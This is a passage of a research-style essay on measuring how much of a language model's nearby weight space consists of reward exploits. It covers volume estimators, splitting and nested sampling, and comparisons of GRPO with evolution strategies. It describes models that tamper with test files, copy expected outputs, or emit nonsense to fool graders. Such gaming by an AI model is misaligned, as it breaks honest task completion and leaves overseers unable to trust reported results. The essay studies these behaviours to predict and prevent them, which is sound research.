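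The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models with an added instruction that described the loophole. The models tampered almost every time with that instruction in the prompt, and almost never once it was removed. An exploit count therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it, which should be the same prompt that training will use.

Large weight changes can produce damaged models that score well by accident. This is most likely when the grader is itself a language model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a model trained against such a grader learned to earn rewards with long stretches of meaningless text, which a badly damaged model might also write. The damaged model would count as an exploit, like a random network that emits digits endlessly, but training is unlikely to reach it. The experimenter can identify these models by asking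 them a few unrelated questions, then report the exploit volume with and without them. Countdown-Code is less vulnerable because a model has to return two working files in the right format to earn any reward.

An intended criterion based on outcomes can catch exploits that nobody thought to list, which flags for planted exploits can't do. The true reward in Countdown-Code depends only on whether the expression solves the original puzzle, so it would catch new ways of fooling the test as well as the known ones. If the criterion may have gaps, the experimenter can read answers to bound the number of exploits it missed. If the experimenter reads the answers of 50 of the 340 apparently honest models and finds no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the share of exploits among those 340 is about 6%, or 20 models. Twenty more exploits would raise the share among all samples from 15% to 20%.

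It can also be unclear whether a failure involves a trick. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with some tests visible to the model and others hidden. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may contain expected outputs copied from the visible tests, or it may just have a bug. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to distinguish the two, and its labels matched human labels 75% to 96% of the time on this benchmark. By the definition used here, a model that fails the hidden tests often enough is an exploit either way. The distinction is still worth reporting because adding visible tests would expose many bugs, but a model that copies expected outputs could copy the new ones too.

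The anchor may already be an exploit, and then nearly all samples close to it will be exploits too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies training against checklists of criteria, provides a useful measure for this case. The measure is how many of the criteria that the grader newly credits after training would be rejected by a panel of stronger graders. This separates what training added from what the starting model already did.

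The same idea works for sampled models. Suppose the anchor passes 120 of 200 puzzles, 90 of them by tampering, and a sample passes the same 120 in the same way plus another 50. If the sample really solves 45 of the new ones, it still counts as an exploit because it solves only 75 puzzles in total, even though 90% of the passes added by the weight change are honest. However, counting only new passes misses some tampering. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions in favour of tampering as training went on. Those puzzles pass both before and after, so the experimenter has to count them separately.

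## Estimating regions that random samples miss

If 5,000 random draws contain no exploit, the exploit volume is probably below 0.06%, but it could be one in 10,000 or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. To estimate it more precisely, an experimenter can train one model to the exploit and another to the intended solution, then measure how far each model's parameters can move in random directions before its behaviour changes. These distances give an estimate of *local volume*, the probability mass of the region around each trained model. The reference distribution is the same for both models and stays centred on the pretrained anchor θ₀. The earlier test of the adapter on a known exploit already produces both models.

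### Measuring a region from its centre

The method comes from Scherlis and Belrose, who adapted an older estimator. It starts from a trained network θ* and has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of change and a cutoff. They mostly use the average KL divergence between the predictions of the trained network and the altered one on a fixed set of inputs, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).
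2. Draw a random direction u.
3. Find how far the weights can move along u before the KL reaches the cutoff. A binary search does this by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Call the distance r(u).
4. Repeat for many directions, usually 100, and combine the distances.

The region consists of every point that one can reach from θ* along a straight line without crossing the cutoff. With n coordinates, its volume is

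volume ≈ Vₙ × average of r(u)ⁿ

where Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Because this ordinary volume can be infinite, Scherlis and Belrose also derive a Gaussian version, which weights every point by a probability density ρ:

local volume ≈ Sₙ × average of ∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ* + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ dt

Here Sₙ is the surface area of the unit ball, and t is the distance from θ*. They set ρ to the distribution of a network's weights before training. To estimate exploit volume, ρ has to be the reference distribution around the pretrained anchor instead.

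Suppose an adapter has 13 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference distribution. The trained exploit lies 5 units from the anchor, at the centre of a ball of exploits with radius 1. The ball's local volume is about 3 in 100 billion. At the rate used earlier, random draws would take about a century to hit it once. If the ball were 4 units from the anchor, its local volume would be 68 times larger.

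A KL cutoff of 0.01 nats admits only near-copies of one trained model, whereas exploit volume includes every model that passes the reward cutoff and fails the intended one. The experimenter can replace KL with the two graders, so that r(u) is the distance at which the model stops being an exploit. This takes longer because each test requires new answers to many problems. Chance errors in the scores also make the boundary harder to locate. The binary search can return the wrong distance if a line leaves the exploit region and enters it again further out. Testing a few extra points along each line reduces that risk.

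### Why the naive estimate is usually far too small

Raising distances to the power n exaggerates small differences between them. With 13 coordinates, doubling r multiplies its contribution to the average by 8,192. With a million coordinates, increasing r by 0.1% multiplies it by about 10⁴³⁴. The average is therefore almost equal to the largest sample, even in the smallest network Scherlis and Belrose tested, which had 4,810 weights.

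The largest sample nearly always underestimates the volume too. Take an ellipsoid with 1,000 semi-axes, half of length 1 and half of length 10. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the semi-axes, about 3.16. But a typical random direction has components along both short and long axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the surface to about 1.41. An estimate from typical directions is therefore too small by about 350 orders of magnitude. Averaging over infinitely many directions would give the correct volume, because extremely rare directions reach much further, but no practical sample contains them.

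Overestimates are much less of a concern. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the naive estimate as a confident lower bound on the volume. The ratio of two such estimates has no similar guarantee. If the estimate for the exploit is 10 orders of magnitude too low and the estimate for the honest solution is 30 too low, the ratio of exploit to honest solution will be 10²⁰ times too high. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes how such errors can make a small region look larger than a big one, if a random direction happens to line up with one of the small region's few long axes.

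*Preconditioning* reduces the error by sampling more often the directions in which the region extends far. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P, which stretches it towards directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly. They measure r along v = Pu and divide rⁿ by |v|ⁿ to correct for the uneven sampling. P has determinant 1, so it doesn't change the volume being estimated. If the region is an ellipsoid and P matches its axes exactly, every direction gives the correct volume.

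Because large overestimates are so unlikely, the best preconditioner is the one that gives the largest volume estimate. In the smallest network, a preconditioner built from the full matrix of curvatures was barely better than none, while one built from only the diagonal was much better. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and couldn't fully explain it. For larger networks, they used the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. When comparing two networks, they also report the naive estimates, since an elaborate preconditioner might suit one region better than the other.

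### Volumes of trained networks

The Pythia 31M figure given earlier, the chance of drawing a near-copy of that language model from its initialization distribution, comes from this method. With a cutoff of 0.01 nats, it is about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or roughly 12 zeros for each of the model's 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL on 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens in total. The true probability could be much higher, and they say it is unclear how close their estimates are. The figure also describes a distribution of untrained networks, so it doesn't indicate how rare an exploit is around a pretrained one.

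The estimated volume depends strongly on the cutoff. For Pythia it grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as expected if KL rises with the square of the distance. At that rate, a tenfold looser cutoff makes the volume for a 13-number adapter about 3 million times larger, at least while the region is small compared with the spread of the reference distribution. The volumes of the exploit and the honest solution must therefore be measured at the same cutoff. A cutoff can also be too tight. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the estimate for one image classifier collapsed because rounding errors prevented the binary search from finding the boundary. A language model that runs in 16-bit numbers would probably have this problem at looser cutoffs.

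Pythia's local volume shrank throughout training, with a rapid drop at the start followed by a smooth, roughly exponential decline. Scherlis and Belrose expected this because a network that has learned more should take more information to specify.

Their other main experiment resembles a comparison between an exploit and an honest solution. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one normally and one with an extra penalty that pushed it to do badly on a held-out "poison" set. Both fit the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It ended with the smaller local volume, even when the researchers measured KL on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the poison set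 and on ordinary new images also diverged sharply.

An exploit could occupy a larger region than an honest solution if it applies one simple rule to every problem. Fan and colleagues also found that poisoned classifiers usually occupied smaller regions, even when wrong labels made up only about 3% of the data. But they saw the same pattern when they compared classifiers trained on 60 handwritten digits with classifiers trained on 60,000. Measured on the same 60 training images, the classifiers trained on more data occupied smaller regions, although they were far better at recognizing new digits.

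### What thirteen coordinates gain

For an ellipsoid, Scherlis and Belrose derive the approximate variance of the log-volume estimate from a single direction:

variance ≈ n³ / (2(n + 2)) × (standard deviation of curvatures / mean curvature)²

Each curvature measures how sharply the cost rises along one axis. If the curvatures vary by as much as their mean, which is reportedly typical of neural networks, the last factor is 1. For Pythia 31M, the variance is about 5 × 10¹⁴, and the typical error in a single estimate is about 10 million orders of magnitude. For n = 13, the variance is about 73, and the typical error is a factor of about 5,000.

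The figure for 13 coordinates is rough because the derivation assumes that the curvature along a random direction stays close to its average, and with so few coordinates it typically differs by 37%. An error of a few orders of magnitude is still small enough to work with. In 13 dimensions the full curvature matrix has only 91 distinct entries, so an experimenter can measure them all and use them for preconditioning. If the remaining variation in curvature is 10% of the mean, the variance falls to 0.73, and 100 directions give the volume of an ellipsoid to within about 10%. With 20 search steps per direction, that takes 2,000 models, or about three minutes at the earlier rate.

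### Regions that a local estimate omits

Even a precise local estimate covers only what lies in a straight line from one trained model. It can miss parts of a curved region that lie around a bend, as well as separate regions elsewhere. In Countdown-Code, for example, the models that change the target and the models that rewrite the test may form two regions, and an estimate around one would leave out the other. Fan and colleagues similarly note that many small regions of ordinary solutions can together outweigh a single large one.

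Training several exploits from different random seeds helps find more regions. If every model along the line between two exploits is also an exploit, the two probably belong to the same region. The volumes of regions that don't overlap can be added, but the sum is still a lower bound on exploit volume, because the training runs may have missed some regions, however many are run.

An experimenter can avoid the restriction to straight lines by drawing samples near the trained exploits and correcting for the uneven sampling with the density weights described earlier. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses this technique, called *importance sampling*, to find prompts that lead a fixed model to produce a rare token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion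 and one in 100,000. Neither paper samples model weights, but the correction is the same. By sampling from a mixture of distributions around all the known exploits, the experimenter would also count any overlap between regions only once.

These distributions can be too narrow or too wide. About three quarters of a 13-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so samples concentrated too closely around the centre miss most of it. In the earlier example, samples with a standard deviation of 1 around the exploit would be too spread out, and only about 4 in a million would land inside the ball.

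### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

*Splitting* estimates rare probabilities without requiring a trained exploit. It reaches the rare region through a series of easier targets. If one model in ten scores above 50%, one in ten of those scores above 60%, and one in ten of those scores above 70%, then one in 1,000 scores above 70%. Estimating three probabilities of 10% takes far fewer samples than estimating one of 0.1%.

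Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a version that sets the targets as it goes. It draws N models from the reference distribution and discards the lowest scorer. A new random draw from among the models that score higher then takes its place. The process continues until every model passes the cutoff. Each replacement shrinks the remaining volume by about one part in N, so after J replacements the estimate is

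p ≈ (1 − 1/N)ᴶ

They prove that this estimate is unbiased if the replacements are exact random draws. For a relative error e, the number of draws is about

((ln p)² − ln p) / e²

compared with 1/(pe²) for direct sampling. With a 10% error and the earlier rate of 2,000 models in 3.2 minutes, this gives:

| Probability | Direct sampling | Time | Ideal splitting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 27 hours | 9,400 | 15 minutes |
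| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 111 days | 20,500 | 33 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 300 years | 45,000 | 72 minutes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10³² | 3 × 10²³ years | 484,000 | 13 hours |

Exact replacements are rarely possible, so the usual substitute is to copy a surviving model and move it by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the current level. If each replacement takes 20 steps, the third row requires about 900,000 models and a full day. With too few steps, the replacements stay too similar to the models they were copied from, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

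The proxy reward is a natural choice of score. The final models then approximate random draws from all models above the reward cutoff, and grading them on the intended criterion gives an estimate of the exploit share. However, the proof assumes that no two models have the same score, and a test of 200 right-or-wrong problems has only 201 possible scores. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) deals with scores that move in jumps. Using a continuous score, like the log-probabilities suggested earlier for sparse rewards, is simpler, but it only works if the experimenter knows which answers to include.

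Splitting can also miss a disconnected region. Suppose honest improvements begin next to the anchor, but the exploits lie beyond a band of low-scoring models. Splitting would discard the models in that band and fill the population with copies of the honest ones. Repeating the run from new random draws may reveal the problem, but if the band is wide enough, every run will miss the exploits and produce the same wrong estimate.

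*Nested sampling* uses the same replacements but records the score at every step, so one run gives the volume above every reward cutoff. This is useful for exploits because the exploit share can change sharply with the cutoff. *How to Distinguish between Cloudy Mini-Neptunes and Water/Volatile-Dominated Super-Earths* (2013), an astronomy paper that uses the method, gives the natural logarithm of the volume after i steps with N models as about −i/N, with an uncertainty of √i/N. Reaching a volume of one in a billion with 1,000 models therefore takes about 20,700 steps and gives an error of about 14% in the volume.

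The method has worked on neural networks. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) used 1,000 models at a time to average predictions over many weight settings. It warns that too few random moves per replacement can bias the result, and the error formula doesn't include that bias.

### Markov chains and thermodynamic integration

A *Markov chain* explores weight space by small random moves. For volume estimation, the moves favour models with a low cost, where the cost could be the KL from a trained exploit. A parameter β controls how strongly. At β = 0, the chain samples from the reference distribution itself, and as β rises it settles closer to the exploit. *Thermodynamic integration* combines the average costs at many values of β:

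ln Z(β) = −∫₀^β (average cost at b) db

Z(β) is the average of exp(−β × cost) over the reference distribution. It is a volume with a soft edge, in which a model that copies the exploit perfectly counts as 1 and a model with a cost far above 1/β counts as almost 0.

This method doesn't assume that the region is reachable along straight lines. Scherlis and Belrose suggest it as a slower but potentially more accurate check on their own estimates, but they haven't run it. They propose using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. For an adapter with 13 parameters, a chain could work without gradients.

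The estimate depends on the chain's averages, which may be wrong if the chain doesn't run long enough to visit all the regions that matter, or if it leaves the region under study. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reported that in small networks, a badly chosen step size sometimes let a chain drop from one solution into another with a lower loss. A chain that starts at an exploit and follows the proxy reward could drift into honest solutions in the same way, and its average would then describe the wrong region. Grading occasional samples on the intended criterion would detect this drift. Smaller steps make it less likely but take longer.

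### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* measures how quickly a region shrinks as the cutoff tightens. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a measure of a network's complexity. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient and c is a constant. (In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.) In an ordinary bowl with n coordinates, λ is n/2, or 6.5 for a 13-number adapter. It is lower when the weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

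A region's volume depends on the constant factor c as well as the coefficient λ. Suppose the exploit region has volume 0.001ε and the honest region has volume ε². The exploit region has the smaller λ, but at ε = 0.1 the honest region is 100 times larger. The exploit region is larger only when ε is below 0.001. Comparing coefficients therefore can't replace comparing volumes at the cutoff the experimenter cares about.

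Researchers usually estimate λ by running SGLD from the trained network and measuring how far the average loss rises above its starting value. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested this approach with five sampling methods on deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose λ can be calculated exactly. In models with up to about 100 million weights, each method was accurate on average at some step size. But many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. A variant that adapts its steps to each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

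For real language models, there is no exact value to check an estimate against. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that when the step size was too large in a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning, while the adaptive variant failed visibly. They also note that existing convergence proofs rely on assumptions that probably don't hold for neural networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't require sampling, but it only works for polynomials in two variables.

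*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the coefficient from prediction to reward. A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The mouse first learned to move up and left wherever the cheese was, and only later to go straight to it. The estimated coefficient rose each time performance improved, so the crude shortcut had a lower coefficient than the real solution. An exploit that ignores the details of each problem might have a low coefficient for the same reason. In the last stage, however, the estimate gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so two models that behave alike can have different coefficients.

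### Narrow and general solutions

A simpler measurement is to add noise to two trained solutions and see which deteriorates faster, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice can also make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which is the general solution. To obtain a narrow solution, a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers penalized changes in its answers on other subjects. When they added noise to both solutions, the loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow one. The general solution also needed a smaller weight change to reach a given loss.

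Both findings suggest that the general solution has the larger local volume, since its region appears to be wider and closer to the pretrained model. But resistance to noise, like typical distance, is only a rough guide to volume, because most of the volume can lie along a few long directions. The experiment also doesn't count reward exploits. Its two solutions imitate the same bad advice and differ in how far the harm spreads, whereas an exploit and an honest solution differ in whether they meet the intended criterion.

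## Comparing sampled volume with what training finds

An exploit share measured by random sampling predicts how often training produces exploits only if training reaches high-scoring models roughly in proportion to their volume. Experiments on small networks give mixed support for this assumption, and those networks started from random weights. There are several reasons to expect the assumption to fail near a pretrained model. An experimenter can test it by training many times in the same subspace the samples came from and counting the runs that end in an exploit.

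### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

Let H be the set of weight settings with a high proxy reward, and μ the reference distribution. In its strong form, the volume hypothesis holds that

P(training ends in A, given that it ends in H) = μ(A) / μ(H)

for every part A of H. If A is the set of exploits, the right-hand side is the exploit share. Training would then be just a fast way to draw random high scorers.

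The *between-basin* form, close to the one Scherlis and Belrose defend, requires this only of whole basins, which are connected regions of high-scoring settings. This form would hold even if training always stopped at the near edge of a basin, as long as training entered each basin at the right rate.

The between-basin form is enough to predict exploits if every basin contains only honest models or only exploiting ones. But if a model can change gradually from a problem-solver into a list-writer without losing reward, the same basin contains both kinds, and the between-basin form doesn't predict which kind training will reach.

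### Evidence from small networks

Chiang et al. found that Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, gave test accuracy comparable to gradient descent. They trained LeNet, an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of images from 2 to 32 training examples. For Guess and Check, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so the random draws could have done much worse.

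The match depends on comparing networks with similar training losses. In a slide deck on *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because most random solutions have higher losses. They also tried larger training sets, using searches that change the weights step by step without gradients. The results were again similar, but they note in the slides that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

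Peleg and Hein traced much of the match to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and training practically stops. With weights in this range, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and Guess and Check 82.8%. Gradient descent reached the 96.3% reported in the first section with a standard choice of starting weights, which made no difference to Guess and Check.

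Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fit every training image, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. Gradient descent therefore moved away from typical random solutions even when it started at one.

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved gradient descent but not Guess and Check, so the benefit came from the optimizer. Adding layers hurt Guess and Check, and either hurt gradient descent too or left it unchanged. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of network training, Guess and Check gets worse with width but better with depth. The two results disagree about depth, so neither can be assumed to hold for other architectures.

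The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared two probabilities for each function f, where a function is a particular pattern of yes-or-no labels on a test set:

- P_SGD(f | S), the chance that training on the data S ends at f
- P_B(f | S), the chance that random weights produce f, given that they fit S

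To estimate the first, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. Every run started from new random weights and stopped as soon as training accuracy reached 100%. To estimate the second, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. The experiments covered several architectures, variants of gradient descent, and datasets that included images and film reviews.

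The two probabilities were strongly correlated. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability under both random sampling and training. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize well mainly because of how weights map to functions, and that the optimizer is responsible for smaller differences.

Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The match can also depend on the assumed distribution of weights. In an earlier comparison of this kind, Valle Pérez and colleagues found a significantly worse correlation when they gave the Gaussian process lower variances. Part of the later study also compares probabilities only for functions that both methods found, which creates a selection effect.

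A more serious limitation for exploit counting is that a method can predict probabilities well across hundreds of orders of magnitude and still be wrong by a factor of two or ten for a particular function. The difference between 15% and 30% of training runs ending in an exploit is only a factor of two, and optimizer settings such as batch size could easily account for it.

Recent theory concerns the volumes themselves. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can closely reproduce the true labels, the random network's error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most on the order of

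wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and constants. This works because one can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and together these copies have far more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalize badly. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Madhow and Wang prove a similar bound for data with some corrupted labels.

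The same reasoning might apply to exploits, since many weight settings could also implement a simple rule that satisfies the grader, such as listing every number. But the theorem is about weights drawn from a box centred on zero, and the distribution around a pretrained model is very different. The theorem also covers only random draws, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

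### Why proportionality may fail near a pretrained model

Mingard and colleagues gave each training run new random weights, whereas fine-tuning runs all start at the same anchor. Fine-tuning runs still differ in the order of the problems and in the sampled answers, but these differences may have little effect on where a run ends. If every run follows nearly the same path, the share of runs that end in exploits will be close to 0% or 100%, whatever the exploits' volume.

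Which of the two it is can depend on how steep the approach is. Suppose an adapter has two trainable numbers, x and y, and the reference distribution draws each uniformly between −10 and 10. The anchor is at x = 0, y = 0 and solves half of the problems. The two numbers have these effects:

- As x rises from 0 to 4, the fraction of problems solved, s, climbs steadily from 50% to 90%. It stays at 50% below this range and at 90% above it.
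- As y rises from 0 to 0.1, the model goes from never writing lists to writing one for every problem it can't solve. The habit persists until y = 0.2 and is absent everywhere else.

The lenient grader accepts every list. If t is the fraction of unsolved problems that get a list, then

proxy reward = s + (1 − s)t

and the intended score is s. With a reward cutoff of 85% and an intended cutoff of 60%, about a third of all draws are honest high scorers and only 0.36% are exploits. The exploit share is about 1%.

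Gradient ascent from the anchor produces an exploit every time. At the start, the reward rises by 10 percentage points per unit of x but by 500 per unit of y. The model therefore moves 50 times as far along y as along x, and it passes the reward cutoff at y = 0.07, when x is about 0.001. Adam, which takes steps of similar size in every coordinate, would also reach the exploit first because it is much closer.

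Longer training doesn't correct this. The slope along x is proportional to 1 − t, so it reaches zero once the model writes a list for every unsolved problem. The reward is then 100%, and solving more problems can't raise it.

If training starts at random points instead, about 1% of the runs that reach the cutoff end in an exploit, because few starting points are near the narrow range of y. In this example, volume predicts how often training finds the exploit well from random starting points but poorly from the anchor.

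The length of training also matters. A process that wandered through weight space for long enough could visit regions in proportion to their volume, regardless of where it started. The GRPO run described earlier moved the weights only about one unit on its first task, which left little chance of this. The runs of Mingard and colleagues were also short, but they started from different random weights, which led them to different regions.

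Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO have a further limitation. In simplified form, their update is

average of (reward − group average) × gradient of ln p(answer)

over answers that the model itself writes. An answer that never appears in the sample contributes nothing. On GSM8K, each run by Morris and colleagues sampled 90,000 answers. If a trick appeared as rarely as the 14 tricks did together in Lyu and colleagues' starting model, about once in 9,200 answers, a whole run of that length would produce only about ten examples unless the rate rose during training.

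A random weight change can directly produce a model that uses such a trick every time, so sampling can count exploits that a policy-gradient run would rarely encounter. Sampling can also undercount exploits that training would encounter often. If the anchor already uses a trick in 5% of its answers, training has plenty of examples to reinforce, even if very few random changes make the model use it every time.

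### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

Direct evidence that optimizers find different high-scoring models comes from Hoy and colleagues, who compared GRPO with evolution strategies, the method that averages random weight changes according to their scores. Both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 200 training problems per task. These were the accuracies, in percent, after training on each task separately:

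| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

GRPO and evolution strategies reach similar scores with different weights. In the runs that trained on the tasks in sequence, the two methods' weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. After training on Countdown, GRPO had left 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 3.8% for evolution strategies.

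Hoy and colleagues then mixed the two sets of weights in three proportions at each stage of the sequence. None of the mixtures caused a large drop in accuracy, which suggests that both solutions lie in the same basin. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to the random drift described earlier, which moves the weights trained by evolution strategies mainly along directions that don't affect the reward.

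The strong form of the volume hypothesis can't hold for both GRPO and evolution strategies. If both methods drew random high scorers from the same distribution, their solutions would typically lie at similar distances from the anchor, but after Countdown one was 87 units away and the other 1. The between-basin form is still consistent with these results, because the two methods appear to have reached the same basin. This offers little reassurance if the basin also contains exploits, since two models in it can earn the same reward and differ in ways the reward doesn't measure. For example, over the four tasks, the score on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 0.8 points with GRPO but fell with evolution strategies.

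Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also found differences in the answers. They measured "solution coverage", or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This is unrelated to coverage of weight space. Their models had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. With enough attempts, even the original Qwen2.5 instruct models beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by evolution strategies.

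They also compared each trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the original on three maths tests. Training with evolution strategies gained 84 problems that the original model had got wrong and lost 24 that it had got right. Training with reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, the trained model gave almost the same wrong answer every time.

Some of this difference may come from the training recipes. The reinforcement learning model in the maths comparison was a public checkpoint from another project, and several of the researchers had helped develop evolution strategies for language models. Still, if reinforcement learning narrows a model to a few rewarded answers, it could also make the model rely on a trick once that trick starts earning reward. That would fit an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues that models learned to write short nonsense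 for a brevity reward in some GRPO runs, but not in runs with evolution strategies.

The frequency of exploits among trained models depends on the optimizer, but exploit volume doesn't, because its definition includes only the anchor, the reference distribution, the two scores and their cutoffs. If exploit volume matched the frequency of exploits among models trained with GRPO, that would therefore be evidence about GRPO only, and an experimenter would have to repeat the comparison for evolution strategies.

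### The many-seed test

The most direct test samples and trains in the same small subspace:

1. **Choose a task and an anchor from which training can reach an exploit.** Countdown-Code with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is a good choice, because Khalifa and colleagues saw this model learn to tamper with the files.
2. **Draw one set of TinyLoRA random matrices and keep it fixed.** Check that the subspace contains both an exploit and an honest solution, using the teachers described in the section on adapters.
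3. **Train in the subspace on the proxy reward from many random seeds.** Choose the learning rate by proxy reward alone, since choosing it by the intended criterion would favour honest runs.
4. **Sample the subspace and estimate the exploit share.** Take the radius from the typical distance that the training runs travelled.
5. **Grade each run on fresh problems, both when it first passes the reward cutoff and when it ends.** Use the same software and the same two cutoffs as for the samples.
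6. **Compare the frequency of exploits among successful runs with the exploit share.**

The first grading in step 5 is necessary because training usually continues past the cutoff. A trained model might earn 99% of the reward, while most sampled high scorers earn just over 85%. In the earlier worked example, exploits made up 15% of the 400 high scorers but could have made up all of the top 50. Comparing trained models at 99% with samples at 86% would then confuse the effect of training with the effect of a higher reward. Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by loss for a similar reason. If hardly any samples reach the trained models' final reward, the fair comparison is between the samples and the trained models when they first cross the cutoff.

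Morris and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but three would be far too few for estimating how often training ends in an exploit. If 30% of runs end in exploits, three runs will contain none about a third of the time. Even 20 runs are too few. At a true frequency of 30%, the expected number of exploits is six, but a true frequency of 15% also produces six or more about 7% of the time.

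To tell a frequency p₁ from a known share p₀, the usual approximation for the number of runs is

n ≈ (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a chance of 90%, 1.28 replaces 0.84. With p₀ at 15% and p₁ at 30%, the formula gives the first row below:

| Comparison of 15% with 30% | Runs for an 80% chance | Runs for a 90% chance |
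|---|---|---|
| Share known exactly | 53 | 74 |
| Share estimated from 400 high scorers | about 65 | about 95 |
| Two kinds of training | 121 of each | 161 of each |

These numbers include only runs that pass the reward cutoff. If one run in five fails, the experimenter needs about 81 runs to get 65 that pass. At 90,000 answers per run, 65 runs produce about 5.9 million answers. Generating them would take roughly an hour and a half at the rate assumed earlier for Countdown-Code, plus time for the gradient steps.

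A second set of runs should start from random draws from the reference distribution rather than from the anchor. In the example with x and y, this change alone reduced the frequency of exploits from 100% to about 1%. If real runs show a similar contrast, the starting point explains why volume fails to predict the results of ordinary fine-tuning. If both sets differ from the exploit share in the same way, the optimizer is a more likely cause.

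Starting a few training runs from sampled exploits would show whether the exploits survive further training, much as Peleg and Hein restarted gradient descent from random solutions. If most of these runs end in honest solutions, the exploits aren't stable under training, and their sampled volume overstates the risk.

A single agreement between share and frequency could be a coincidence, so the experimenter should repeat the test where the share is different. For example, the experimenter could test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning it on a few tampering examples. If the fine-tuning raised the share from 2% to 40% and the frequency among training runs from 4% to 45%, that would be much better evidence than a single match at 15%. The experimenter should also repeat the test in several random subspaces, because 65 runs in one subspace show only how training behaves in that subspace.

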